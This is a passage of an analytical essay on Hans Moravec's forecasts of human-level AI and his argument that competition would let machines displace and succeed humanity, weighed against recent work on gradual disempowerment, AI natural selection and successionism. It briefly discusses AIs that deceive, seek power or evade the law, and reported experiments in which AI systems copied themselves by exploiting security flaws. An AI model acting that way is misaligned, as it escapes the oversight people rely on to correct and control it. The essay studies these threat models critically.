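The AI of 1986 was nowhere near human equivalence. Its main commercial success was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, relays an estimate that by 1986 one such program, which configured customers' computer orders, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million a year. He also quotes a 1984 magazine article, according to which the AI researchers Marvin Minsky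 and Roger Schank thought expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. This fits Moravec's view that existing methods lacked only computing power, but these methods were good only for specialized work.

By the time a million dollars bought the computing power of a million PDP-10s, no program on any computer could think as well as a person, but AI had improved in the areas where Moravec had found it weakest. His 2003 article describes robots that mapped unfamiliar offices, vehicles that drove across continents largely unaided, and commercial programs that recognized text and speech. But the best office robots that relied on sonar still got lost every few days, and customers tended to reject a robot that worked flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner.

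This is not quite a fair test of the 1976 forecast, because nobody devoted a computer of that size to a general artificial mind. A fairer test is Moravec's prediction, in the same article, that by about 2020 there would be "universal robots" that could do almost any simple chore. They would run at 10 billion instructions a second, which he reckoned was the mental power of a lizard. Personal computers passed that speed years before 2020, but no robot with those abilities was on sale in 2020.

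### Can brains tell us when AI will arrive?

The mathematician Claude Shannon had identified the main difficulty with such forecasts before Moravec made his. In 1963 he wrote, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that even with as many circuit elements as the brain has neurons, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. A forecaster can use price trends to estimate when that many elements will be affordable, but not when anyone will know how to connect them.

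Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, turned this into a general argument in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued against forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the brain, because the resources one solution uses are a poor guide to what a very different solution will need. For example, the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers use 20 watts. Researchers might need far less computing than a brain does if they understood intelligence well, or far more if they understood it poorly.

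He also doubted that anyone can predict when this kind of invention will arrive. People foresaw airplanes and nuclear weapons, but hardly anyone predicted that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945, and some experts thought they were fifty years away when they were only two.

In the first imaginary conversation in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, set in 1988, Moravec says that *Mind Children* predicts strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". Several readers objected that the book makes no such prediction. It gives 2010 as the latest date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, and a section called "Human equivalence in 40 years" points to 2028. They thought Yudkowsky had assumed that Moravec expected strong AI as soon as the largest computers were powerful enough.

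The readers were right about the book, but the criticism does apply to the Analog essay, where Moravec explicitly supposed that software would keep pace with hardware, so that thinking machines would begin to appear when the hardware did, in ten years. He had also predicted smart machines by 2010 in the Endless Frontier essay, but he based that date on the pace of evolution rather than the power of computers.

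The best defense of Moravec's approach is that, with exponential growth, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the forecast by relatively few years. If prices fall tenfold every five years, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast only five years too early. Moravec raised his estimate a hundredfold between 1976 and 1998, which at that rate adds ten years. Uncertainty by a factor of 10,000 corresponds to 20 years, so a forecast can still be useful in identifying which decades to watch.

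However, such errors add up. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power that would match a brain, from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, corresponds to 20 years of growth at this rate. The difference between a $1,000 computer and a $10 million one adds another 20. Forecasts can therefore differ by up to 40 years even before considering whether anyone will know how to write the program. Exponential growth in hardware does not limit that uncertainty.

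The record of past forecasts is too limited to settle the matter. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 published predictions of human-level AI and found only three made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain. Muehlhauser warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collection, because about 70 percent of its forecasts came from three fairly narrow groups of people.

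The review does show how unusual Moravec was. After about 1973, few experts discussed the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades, because earlier predictions had embarrassed the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected it within 20 years and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take between five and 500 years, and that it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. His range was so wide that it was hard to prove wrong and would not have helped anyone decide what to do in the 1980s.

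Forecasts based on the brain can also be too late. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's 2020 forecast put the chance of transformative AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Yudkowsky expected it sooner, and had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. His argument implies that brain-based forecasts will tend to be late when researchers are finding better methods quickly. Cotra underestimated how quickly methods would improve. Moravec's 1976 forecast was too early because he assumed that researchers already had the methods they needed.

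## Why machines would displace people

The 1976 essay went no further than affordable hardware for human equivalence. In the last section of the Analog essay, Moravec supposed that the software also existed, along with sensors and mechanical limbs as good as ours, and asked "What then?" He answered that people would become a vanishing minority in their own civilization. He thought competition between societies that used more machines and societies that used fewer would be enough to cause this, even if machines never turned against anyone.

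### The argument

Moravec made his case in a few paragraphs of ordinary prose, which contain five premises:

1. A machine as clever as a person would cost far less to make and keep, so the same resources would support more of them.
2. Engineers could specialize machines for particular jobs, and build them for places where keeping people alive is very expensive, such as the deep ocean and outer space.
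3. Machines could work as programmers and engineers and design better successors, with no reason to stop at the human level.
4. Societies compete, and the ones that can sustain the fastest expansion come to dominate sooner or later.
5. A society with more machines per person expands faster.

Moravec concluded that the societies with the fewest people per machine would eventually account for most of the intelligent activity in the solar system, and that "the ratio of people to machines approaches zero".

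The first premise depended on further progress. A million KA-10s, which Moravec thought would match one brain, would have drawn 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large power stations. A person was much cheaper to run. But once the hardware is cheap, machines have another advantage, which Moravec left out of this part of the essay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence without any sudden takeover, points out that human expertise takes years of training and can't be copied, whereas a company can duplicate an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers also have to pay people a minimum wage, meet safety standards and contribute to social security, and few such rules apply to AI.

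Moravec wrote that people would be outclassed "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made". His argument is based on what machines cost and how fast they multiply, and a kind machine can be as cheap and multiply as fast as an unkind one. In the Endless Frontier essay, he called machines "our obedient and able slaves" but still expected them to make people obsolete.

### Shares and numbers

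A group's share of a population can shrink to almost nothing even while the group grows. Suppose a population starts with a million people and a million machines, and the number of machines doubles every 2 years while the number of people doubles every 50.

| Years | People | Machines | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1.15 million | 32 million | 1 in 29 |
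| 20 | 1.32 million | 1 billion | 1 in 777 |
| 50 | 2 million | 34 trillion | 1 in 17 million |

After 50 years there are twice as many people, and no machine has harmed any of them. If the machines keep growing faster than the people, the human share approaches zero, and these particular rates only affect how soon that happens.

Moravec wrote in the Endless Frontier essay that humans "will not necessarily become fewer, but the machines will multiply faster". Neither essay describes machines killing people, but he also made the stronger claim that intelligent machines "threaten our existence because they are alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". When two species live off the same limited supplies, the growth of one can starve the other.

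Whether a shrinking share leads to shrinking numbers depends on whether some resource runs out. Expanding into space would only postpone the shortage. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If machines started with the amount that reaches the Earth and doubled their use every two years, they would need the Sun's whole output after 62 years. After that, they could expand in the solar system only by using energy more efficiently or by taking what somebody else was using.

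Kulveit and colleagues similarly distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich, perhaps richer than ever, but a growing share of the economy serves other purposes. In the absolute kind, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy is wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Artists from these peoples have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in.

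### The case from space industry

Moravec wrote when many people were enthusiastic about settling space. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill had proposed enormous rotating colonies in orbit, with farms and towns inside, built largely from material mined on the Moon. Moravec expected people to live in such "little Earths" soon, but thought the colonies would become uneconomical once machines could do the colonists' work.

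Moravec's main evidence was the cost of past missions. Apollo had put people on the Moon for forty billion dollars, whereas Viking had landed machines on Mars for one billion. Machines don't need the air pressure, artificial gravity and radiation shielding that a human colony does, and he imagined one that would "live in free space and love it", taking in the unfiltered sunlight. The materials for a colony could be used to build automatic factories instead.

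The comparison between Viking and Apollo is only suggestive, because the missions did different work. Viking's landers could not move to examine an interesting rock. Moravec partly acknowledged this when he wrote that landers as capable as humans would have told us more about Mars than Apollo did about the Moon. His point about Viking's low price is therefore an argument about future machines.

In Moravec's account, the first space industries would buy raw materials from Earth or from human settlements, process them with machines under human supervision, and sell the products at a profit. Because people are expensive to keep in space, there would be more machinery per person than on Earth from the start, and the ratio would rise as the machines improved. Eventually, solar-powered robots in the asteroids would mine materials, carry them to plants left open because there would be no air to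 keep in, and make parts for more robots and plants. If they built new machines faster than the old ones wore out, the system would grow exponentially.

Space matters to the argument because people are at the greatest disadvantage there and because it has room for a long period of growth. But it also weakens the claim that machines and people share a niche. Machines that thrive in a vacuum have less reason to compete for farmland, and a large machine civilization in the asteroids could leave the people on Earth with everything they have now. Half a century later, nobody has built an O'Neill colony or a self-reproducing factory in space, so the comparison between them remains untested.

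### Machines that design machines

Moravec considered self-improvement the machines' most important advantage. They could work on the software and hardware that "make them what they are", and each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. To show that progress would not stop at the human level, he asked what a really big computer would be like if a pocket calculator could out-think a person. This is a good argument, because if a small machine can match a person, there is no obvious reason why one with a million times the processing power couldn't do better.

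The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, published the best-known earlier version of this idea in 1965. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) quotes the passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted this forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

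Good began with a machine already far better than people at everything, and his argument does not depend on competition between societies. Moravec began with machines only as clever as people but cheap enough to employ in large numbers. He also explained why people would keep building them even after seeing where it led, which Good did not do in his passage. They differed most over docility, which Good made a condition of a favorable outcome. Moravec thought that even docile machines would outclass us.

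Neither man showed that improvement would speed up. It would if each generation of machines designed the next in half the time, and any number of generations would then fit into twice the time the first one took. But if each improvement made the next correspondingly harder to find, smarter designers would only keep progress steady. Moravec wrote that the rate would "quicken further" as more machines joined the work, but he did not consider how much harder the problems might become.

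His argument rests on weaker assumptions than Good's, however. Even if machines never became smarter than people, they would multiply faster because they are cheap to maintain and quick to copy. Self-improvement would make the gap grow sooner, and it is the premise on which there has been the most progress. Estep reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's software, up from a few percent before February 2025. People still decide what the company builds, so the models are not yet designing their successors.

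### Ownership and control

Moravec thought the human part of a mixed society of people and machines would become "a parasitic drag" on the rest. But the size of the drag depends on what people take from the society, so a successful society may not have to give up its people.

Suppose two societies start with equal numbers of machines, which double every two years if all their output goes into building more. One society has no people. The other initially spends a tenth of its output on supporting a fixed number of people. It grows more slowly at first, but as its machines multiply, supporting those people takes a smaller share of its output, and it soon grows about as fast as the first society. It ends up about a tenth smaller, or less than four months behind.

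People could even get richer. If they took 1 percent of the output forever, their society would be only 16 percent smaller after 50 years than one that gave them nothing, and that 1 percent would by then be about 280,000 times the machines' total initial output. Competition of this kind strongly suggests that the human share would shrink, but it gives little reason to expect a growing society to abandon its people.

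Obeying people would slow a machine society's growth far more than supporting them would. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that hand more decisions to AI, because the machines will decide faster and better. If waiting for people's approval lengthened a society's doubling time from two years to three, after 50 years it would be over 300 times smaller than a rival that did not wait. Moravec did not separate the burden of supporting people from that of obeying them, and his argument applies much better to the second.

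Law might still let people own what the machines produce. A few thousand shareholders could in principle own trillions of machines, and computer chips already outnumber people without anyone feeling displaced by them. Moravec at first assumed that somebody would own the asteroid factories, since he wrote that a small fraction of their output "could make someone very, very rich". Later on the same page the machines "explode into the universe, leaving us behind", but he never explained how the owner lost control of them.

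In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that property and political rights have been fairly secure partly because states need their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. About 60 percent of America's national income has gone to labor for over a century. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to the public. Those companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and opinion, which would make them richer still. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have seized property and revoked rights even when they depended on people.

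This argument is plausible, but it considers only incentives, and other things also keep rights in place. Rich countries support many people who will never work again. Whether the machines are benevolent also matters a great deal. Machines that reliably followed the law could protect a human minority's property, including against other people. Moravec was right that benevolence would not preserve our share of the population, but it could determine whether the humans in that small minority lived well.

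Estep gives another account of how people might lose control, the closest to Moravec's. In both, the machines need no ambitions of their own. Many theorists have predicted that an AI with a fixed goal will try to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. Estep argues that today's language models have no such goal, and that their human controllers do these things for them. Companies guard their models against theft and interference, make them more capable and raise money for more computers. As the models improve, the companies let them make more of the decisions.

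### Is this natural selection?

Moravec wrote that societies and economies are "as surely subject to evolutionary pressures as biological organisms". The comparison between machines and species was already old. Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* quotes the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants".

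Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, made the comparison more exact. Natural selection occurs wherever a population meets three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some kinds spread faster than others.

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions. Companies will use many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whichever work best. Companies will also hand more and more decisions to AI to keep up with their competitors, and "companies and countries that resist" will lose out.

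So far this is very close to Moravec, but Hendrycks also expects deceptive and power-seeking systems to spread over many generations. Suppose one company instructs its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will imitate it. Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that their behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Moravec thought benevolent machines would outclass us, but Hendrycks doubts that machines would stay benevolent for long.

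Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too easy to meet to support that prediction. Dogs meet them, since they vary, inherit traits and breed at different rates, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people decide which dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people choose which AI systems to copy, AI is a domesticated species, though not necessarily a safe one, because some people may want dangerous systems, just as some owners want fighting dogs. The danger that Hendrycks describes would arise if AI systems "went feral" and copied themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich add that machines that redesigned themselves would do so with foresight, so even then selection might not be blind.

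Scientists took up the same dispute in 2026. In April, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reported a warning from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguished a "breeder" scenario, in which people select the systems, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which the systems spread in the open. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the ecosystem scenario was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) maintain that even breeding is risky, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behavior and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other computers by exploiting security flaws. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the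 distinction useful but want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a system has become able to evolve.

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution requires more than copying. The copies must also differ in ways they pass on, and the more successful ones must spread.

Most of this dispute does not affect Moravec's argument, because he did not rely on blind selection among machines. He expected random mutation and natural selection to give way to a much faster evolution guided by intelligence. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing AI systems from Lamarckian evolution, in which later systems inherit what earlier ones learned, and from agent-directed evolution, in which the systems decide where to search for improvements. The work of Moravec's machine engineers fits mainly into the last two categories.

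Moravec relied on selection among societies, but the analogy with biology is loose. Boudry and Friederich treat empires and human societies as a marginal case of natural selection, because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Societies also copy one another. A country that falls behind can buy its neighbor's machines instead of withering away, which would spread the machines without replacing the society.

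A society that keeps growing faster than another will eventually be larger, whether or not biology is involved. But a larger society does not necessarily dominate a smaller one. Small, slow-growing countries exist beside much larger ones today, and the richest populations are not the ones that grow fastest in number. Moravec also had to assume that faster-growing societies would use their size against slower ones, or at least outbid them for things they could not do without.

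Humans and machines might also not be clearly separate competitors. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a proposal by the biologists Rainey and Hochberg, which they call speculative, that humans and AI could come to function as a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes once fused to form the ancestor of complex cells. Moravec had his own version, in which people would join the machines by transferring their minds.

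### Could people agree to stop?

In the Endless Frontier essay, Moravec raised the objection that any sane person would try to delay these developments for as long as possible. He replied that if the United States alone halted technological development, the Soviet Union would soon overpower it or its trading partners would outcompete it. The ideals behind the decision, he wrote, would then matter as little to the world as the opinions of religious cults. He thought the whole human race was very unlikely to halt, and that doing so would end in extinction anyway.

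The reply is convincing as an argument against halting all new technology, but few people who worry about intelligent machines want that. A country could refuse to build machines that replace people and still develop better medicines, aircraft and weapons. In 1969 the United States gave up its offensive biological weapons program on its own. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons three years later and secretly expanded its program, but the United States did not succumb. The example supports Moravec's suspicion of rivals, but it also shows that a country can give up one technology and survive. This was an easy case, though, because germ weapons earn no money and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Machines that could do any job would be very profitable, so giving them up would cost much more.

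Moravec also did not consider the cases between one country acting alone and all of humanity acting together. Two or three leading powers might agree to limits they could verify, especially if only they could build the most advanced machines. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent the competition on which natural selection depends, but says the amount needed would be unprecedented. Kulveit and colleagues are more doubtful, because companies that profit from replacing people would use their money and influence to oppose any limits. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

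In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Jedlička thinks such scenarios leave out most of what societies do when threatened. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse, so that people in their scenario slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In reality people organize, governments change course and conflicts break out. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expecting powerful AI could therefore disrupt a society before the machines do.

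The criticism applies even more to Moravec, who describes societies by their growth rates and does not consider elections, strikes or revolts. A public that feared replacement might accept slower growth, or forbid certain machines, long before people became a small minority. But opposition within a country would not remove the competition from rivals that Moravec describes. Jedlička expects different political systems to adopt AI at different speeds, and on Moravec's account the rest would have to keep up with the fastest.

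## Whether people should welcome machine successors

Moravec's forecast that machines would displace people could be right even if the result were terrible. But he also thought people should be glad to have such successors, and that claim needs reasons of its own. In the Analog manuscript, Moravec went from the forecast to the approval in two sentences. He predicted that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe", and then wrote that this "may not be as bad as it sounds". He gave four reasons:

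1. The machines would be our descendants, through culture instead of genes.
2. They could take along everything we consider important, including the information in our minds and genes. They could even bring back a whole human community if there were ever a reason to.
3. Each of us will die anyway, and our only hope of immortality is in our children and our culture, so we should be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible.
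4. Sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or invaders from the stars will destroy any culture that holds back its own growth.

Moravec was surer of the second reason in the Endless Frontier essay, where he wrote that the machines "will certainly take along everything we consider important". In the Analog manuscript, he wrote only that they can, and "probably should". He did not explain why the machines would do this.

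Sutton, the best-known recent defender of succession, separates the forecast from the approval more sharply. In September 2025 he told Patel that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. He gave four reasons: nobody governs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Patel agreed with all of this but did not share Sutton's enthusiasm.

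Sutton was enthusiastic for different reasons. He thought that understanding the human mind would be a triumph, because people have tried to do it for thousands of years. It would also begin the last of four great stages of the universe, after dust, stars and life. In this stage, designed things would take over from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work. This contrast fits present AI badly, because developers train models whose workings they cannot fully explain.

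### Descent through culture

It makes some sense to call machines our descendants, even though they won't carry our genes. People who adopt a child pass on a language, habits and values but no genes, and they are still parents. Even a biological descendant ten generations from now will have inherited only about a thousandth of their DNA from you, so anyone who cares about people in the distant future must care about something besides genes.

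The cultural tie has also become closer than Moravec had reason to expect, because today's language models learn from human writing. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York on creating an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that "on the cosmic level" it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

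That tie may not last. In *The future of AI*, Sutton predicts that AI will eventually learn from its own experience instead of from human data. He reminded Patel that the game-playing program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor without using human knowledge. If machines learned everything this way, humans might contribute little to them beyond creating them.

A successor can also inherit a culture and still destroy the people who made it. When the Romans sacked Corinth in 146 BC, they killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery, and shipped the art home to admire. Greek culture flourished in Rome, but that gave the Corinthians no reason to welcome the Romans.

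Sutton thinks it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them, though he finds it odd that people could choose how to see something they feel so strongly about. If it is a choice, calling the machines our children cannot be the reason for welcoming them, and we would first need to know what they were like. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of them. He wanted people to treat AI the way good parents treat their children, leaving them to choose their own careers but teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel thought not, but said this does not stop anyone from giving their children a good education.

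Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected the family comparison. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes Moravec's book *Robot* at length and replies that robots "would in no sense be our children". He was writing partly about people who moved their minds into machines, and feared that even they would lose their humanity. After a career of trying to make software reliable, he thought people tend to overestimate their ability to design things.

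### Death, records and extinction

Our mortality is no reason to be indifferent to who comes after us. Moravec placed our hope of immortality in both our children and our culture, but then considered only culture in his argument. A civilization of machines would not satisfy people who want grandchildren. Moravec himself did not fully accept that everyone must die, since in the Endless Frontier essay he counted himself among those who expected to see methods of extending human life.

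The machines' records might not make up for the loss. A record of someone's genes preserves very little of that person. Identical twins start with the same genes, but if one dies, the other is no substitute. A complete record of a brain would hold much more, but even if it could restore the same person, it would have no thoughts or experiences while in storage. Moravec promised a revival only "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose", and the machines would decide whether one had arisen.

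Moravec later imagined a more generous outcome. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* includes an excerpt from a book Moravec planned to publish in 1994. In the excerpt, an expanding region of thinking matter absorbs whole inhabited planets and re-creates them as simulations, whose inhabitants may go on living "as if nothing had happened". Moravec calculated that physics would allow the matter of one human body to store the living worlds of a thousand galaxies, so keeping everyone would need little of the machines' matter. But he also calculated that the same matter could hold a quadrillion minds, each with a quadrillion times the capacity of ours. The simulated people would be safe only as long as their "powerful patrons" did not prefer to use the space for something else.

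In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) separates Going Extinct, the process by which people disappear, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process matters, so extinction is bad if it involves suffering or early death, but not if everyone simply chooses to have no children. On further-loss views, the absence of people is a loss as well. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for example, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

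Moravec's reasons mainly address further-loss views. Someone who regrets that humanity would leave its scientific work unfinished might be content for machines to finish it. Machines could even be an enormous gain for someone who wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. Torres cites estimates that vast computers could support at least 10^58 digital people. On this view, calling the machines "progeny" matters a great deal, because whether humanity has died out depends on whether they count as part of it.

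Torres holds an equivalence view, and would object mainly to how the succession came about. Torres would see nothing bad in people dying out because they freely chose to have fewer children. But if the machines killed or starved people, Torres would not accept that the machines' later achievements made up for it.

### Would the successors be conscious?

In the essays, Moravec assumed that thinking machines would have minds much like ours. He gave his reasons in an interview with Blair. He said a robot needs an internal model of the objects around it. If it deals with people or other robots, it must also predict their behavior, so it needs models of their psychology and emotions. If a robot were built to make its owner happy, another robot using such models would call its behavior loving. A robot that applied the same models to its own behavior could report "I was loving" or "I was afraid".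 Moravec thought this amounted to "something very close to human consciousness".

Moravec's account explains how a robot could come to describe itself as afraid, but the robot might do so without feeling anything. Such reports are even harder to interpret when they come from language models, which could have learned the descriptions from human writing. Joy recalls a 1998 conversation in which the philosopher John Searle argued that robots could not be conscious, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots. Neither Moravec's account nor Searle's denial has settled whether robots can be conscious.

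Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organized the New York symposium, thinks the answer depends almost entirely on whether machines could be conscious. The notes to his interview series on a "worthy successor" say he is exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He told the symposium that consciousness is a flame and humanity the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry it much farther, and experience kinds of bliss and moral value that we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Keeping the future human might prevent an immense amount of happiness if he is right about what machines could feel, but replacing us with machines that felt nothing would extinguish consciousness.

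Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, treats this uncertainty as a reason to wait. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) argues that because we do not understand consciousness or value, replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy everything that matters. This is a strong argument, since a society that waits can still hand over power later. His case does not depend on denying that AI could matter morally. He thinks flat denials are unsound, and expects AIs to argue against them on their own behalf.

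If machines were conscious, people would owe them decent treatment. Sutton, in *Creating Human-level AI*, warns against enslaving AIs, which he considers wrong and also dangerous, because superintelligent slaves would be superintelligent adversaries. He tells his audience to "Lose your sense of entitlement" and to include AIs in their circle of empathy. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also suggested regarding some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more as citizens than as tools. But citizens can share a country without replacing one another, so someone could accept Sutton's argument against enslaving AIs and still want people to exist in a thousand years.

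### Does survival require successors?

Moravec wrote in the Endless Frontier essay that if the whole human race gave up progress, the result would be "almost certain extinction". He was right that any society with a constant risk of destruction will eventually perish. If the risk is 10 percent a century, its chance of lasting 5,000 years is about half a percent. He thought growth offered a way out because bigger disasters are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever". He was also right about the mathematics. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81 percent.

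The dangers Moravec lists give less support to his conclusion about machines, because people could guard against them with telescopes, vaccines and settlements away from Earth while remaining in charge. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, without any machine of human-level intelligence. (Another danger on his list, the Sun going nova, will not happen, because the Sun is not that kind of star.) To argue from growth to succession, Moravec also needs his claim about competition, that societies with more people per machine grow too slowly.

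His argument also depends on a broad meaning of "survive". If a machine culture outlived every human being, our species would still be extinct. Only someone who already accepts the machines as our descendants would call that survival, so the argument cannot persuade people to accept them.

Growth may not be very urgent as a defense against nature, either. Mammal species typically last around a million years, which suggests that the risk of extinction from natural disasters is roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Torres thinks most of today's extinction risk comes from technology and, though skeptical of such forecasts, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. If Ord were right, and a century's delay reduced the danger from AI by just one percentage point, that reduction would be a hundred times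 the added risk from nature.

Moravec could reply that nuclear war or an engineered disease might destroy us while we waited. Joy especially feared a deliberately made plague, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought new technologies would let small groups cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, so he wanted people to proceed much more cautiously and consider giving up some technologies. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published a month later, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic. The danger of a plague isn't enough to establish either side's position, because more knowledge helps people make diseases as well as cure them, and the balance may differ from one technology to another.

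### The people alive now

A future culture could be stronger than ours and still have no right to push living people aside. Moravec barely discussed those people's interests in the essays, but he discussed them later in *Robot*. In a passage that Joy quotes, he compared people to the marsupials of South America, which nearly all died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans were "squeezed out of existence". He thought governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

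When Blair asked about unemployment, Moravec proposed extending Social Security to workers replaced by machines and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. Taxes on automated companies would support everyone. He admitted that this was socialist redistribution, "despite my free-market reflexes". The plan would provide for people already alive but give them no say in whether machines succeeded them.

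Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This condition could rule out most of the ways succession might happen. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring succession about are force and trickery. Sutton's partial answer is that most people have never had much influence over nuclear weapons or their own governments. He also finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way. But companies that build successors are also making the future go their way, and people who have little influence now may reasonably object to losing what they have.

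Kulveit accepts that a wiser and better organized humanity might choose succession after long reflection. He objects that "successionists", as he calls those who want AI to replace humanity, defend this modest possibility and then treat it as support for whichever successors are likely to come first. He also lists claims about the "arc of history" among the warning signs, saying that every genocidal ideology has made them.

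Most of Kulveit's essay is about why successionism spreads, not whether it is true. He argues that people who build AI know it might be disastrous but want to think well of themselves, and that believing the machines are humanity's rightful heirs relieves this tension. One of his examples is Moravec, who described future machines as "ourselves in more potent form". The explanation fits Moravec only partly. He was building robots and expected them to outclass us, but he told Blair that as a child he had been very disappointed to realize he wasn't a robot, so he seems to have liked the idea long before he had any reason to feel guilty.

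Moravec's influence on the later defenders is harder to trace. Sutton's slides reuse Moravec's 1998 chart of computing power but not his reasons for welcoming successors, and Sutton did not mention him when discussing succession with Patel. Vox begins its history of the movement in 2015, when Google cofounder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over. Torres told Jacobin (2025) that many technology leaders, including Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, now see replacing humans with digital posthumans as progress. Torres groups together people with different hopes, since Musk opposed Page and has said he wants humans to merge with AI.

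By 2026 the dispute had spread beyond a few roboticists. Vox reported that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium, as did people from think tanks that shape American policy on AI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Pope Leo, on Carson's side of the dispute, wrote in an encyclical of "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

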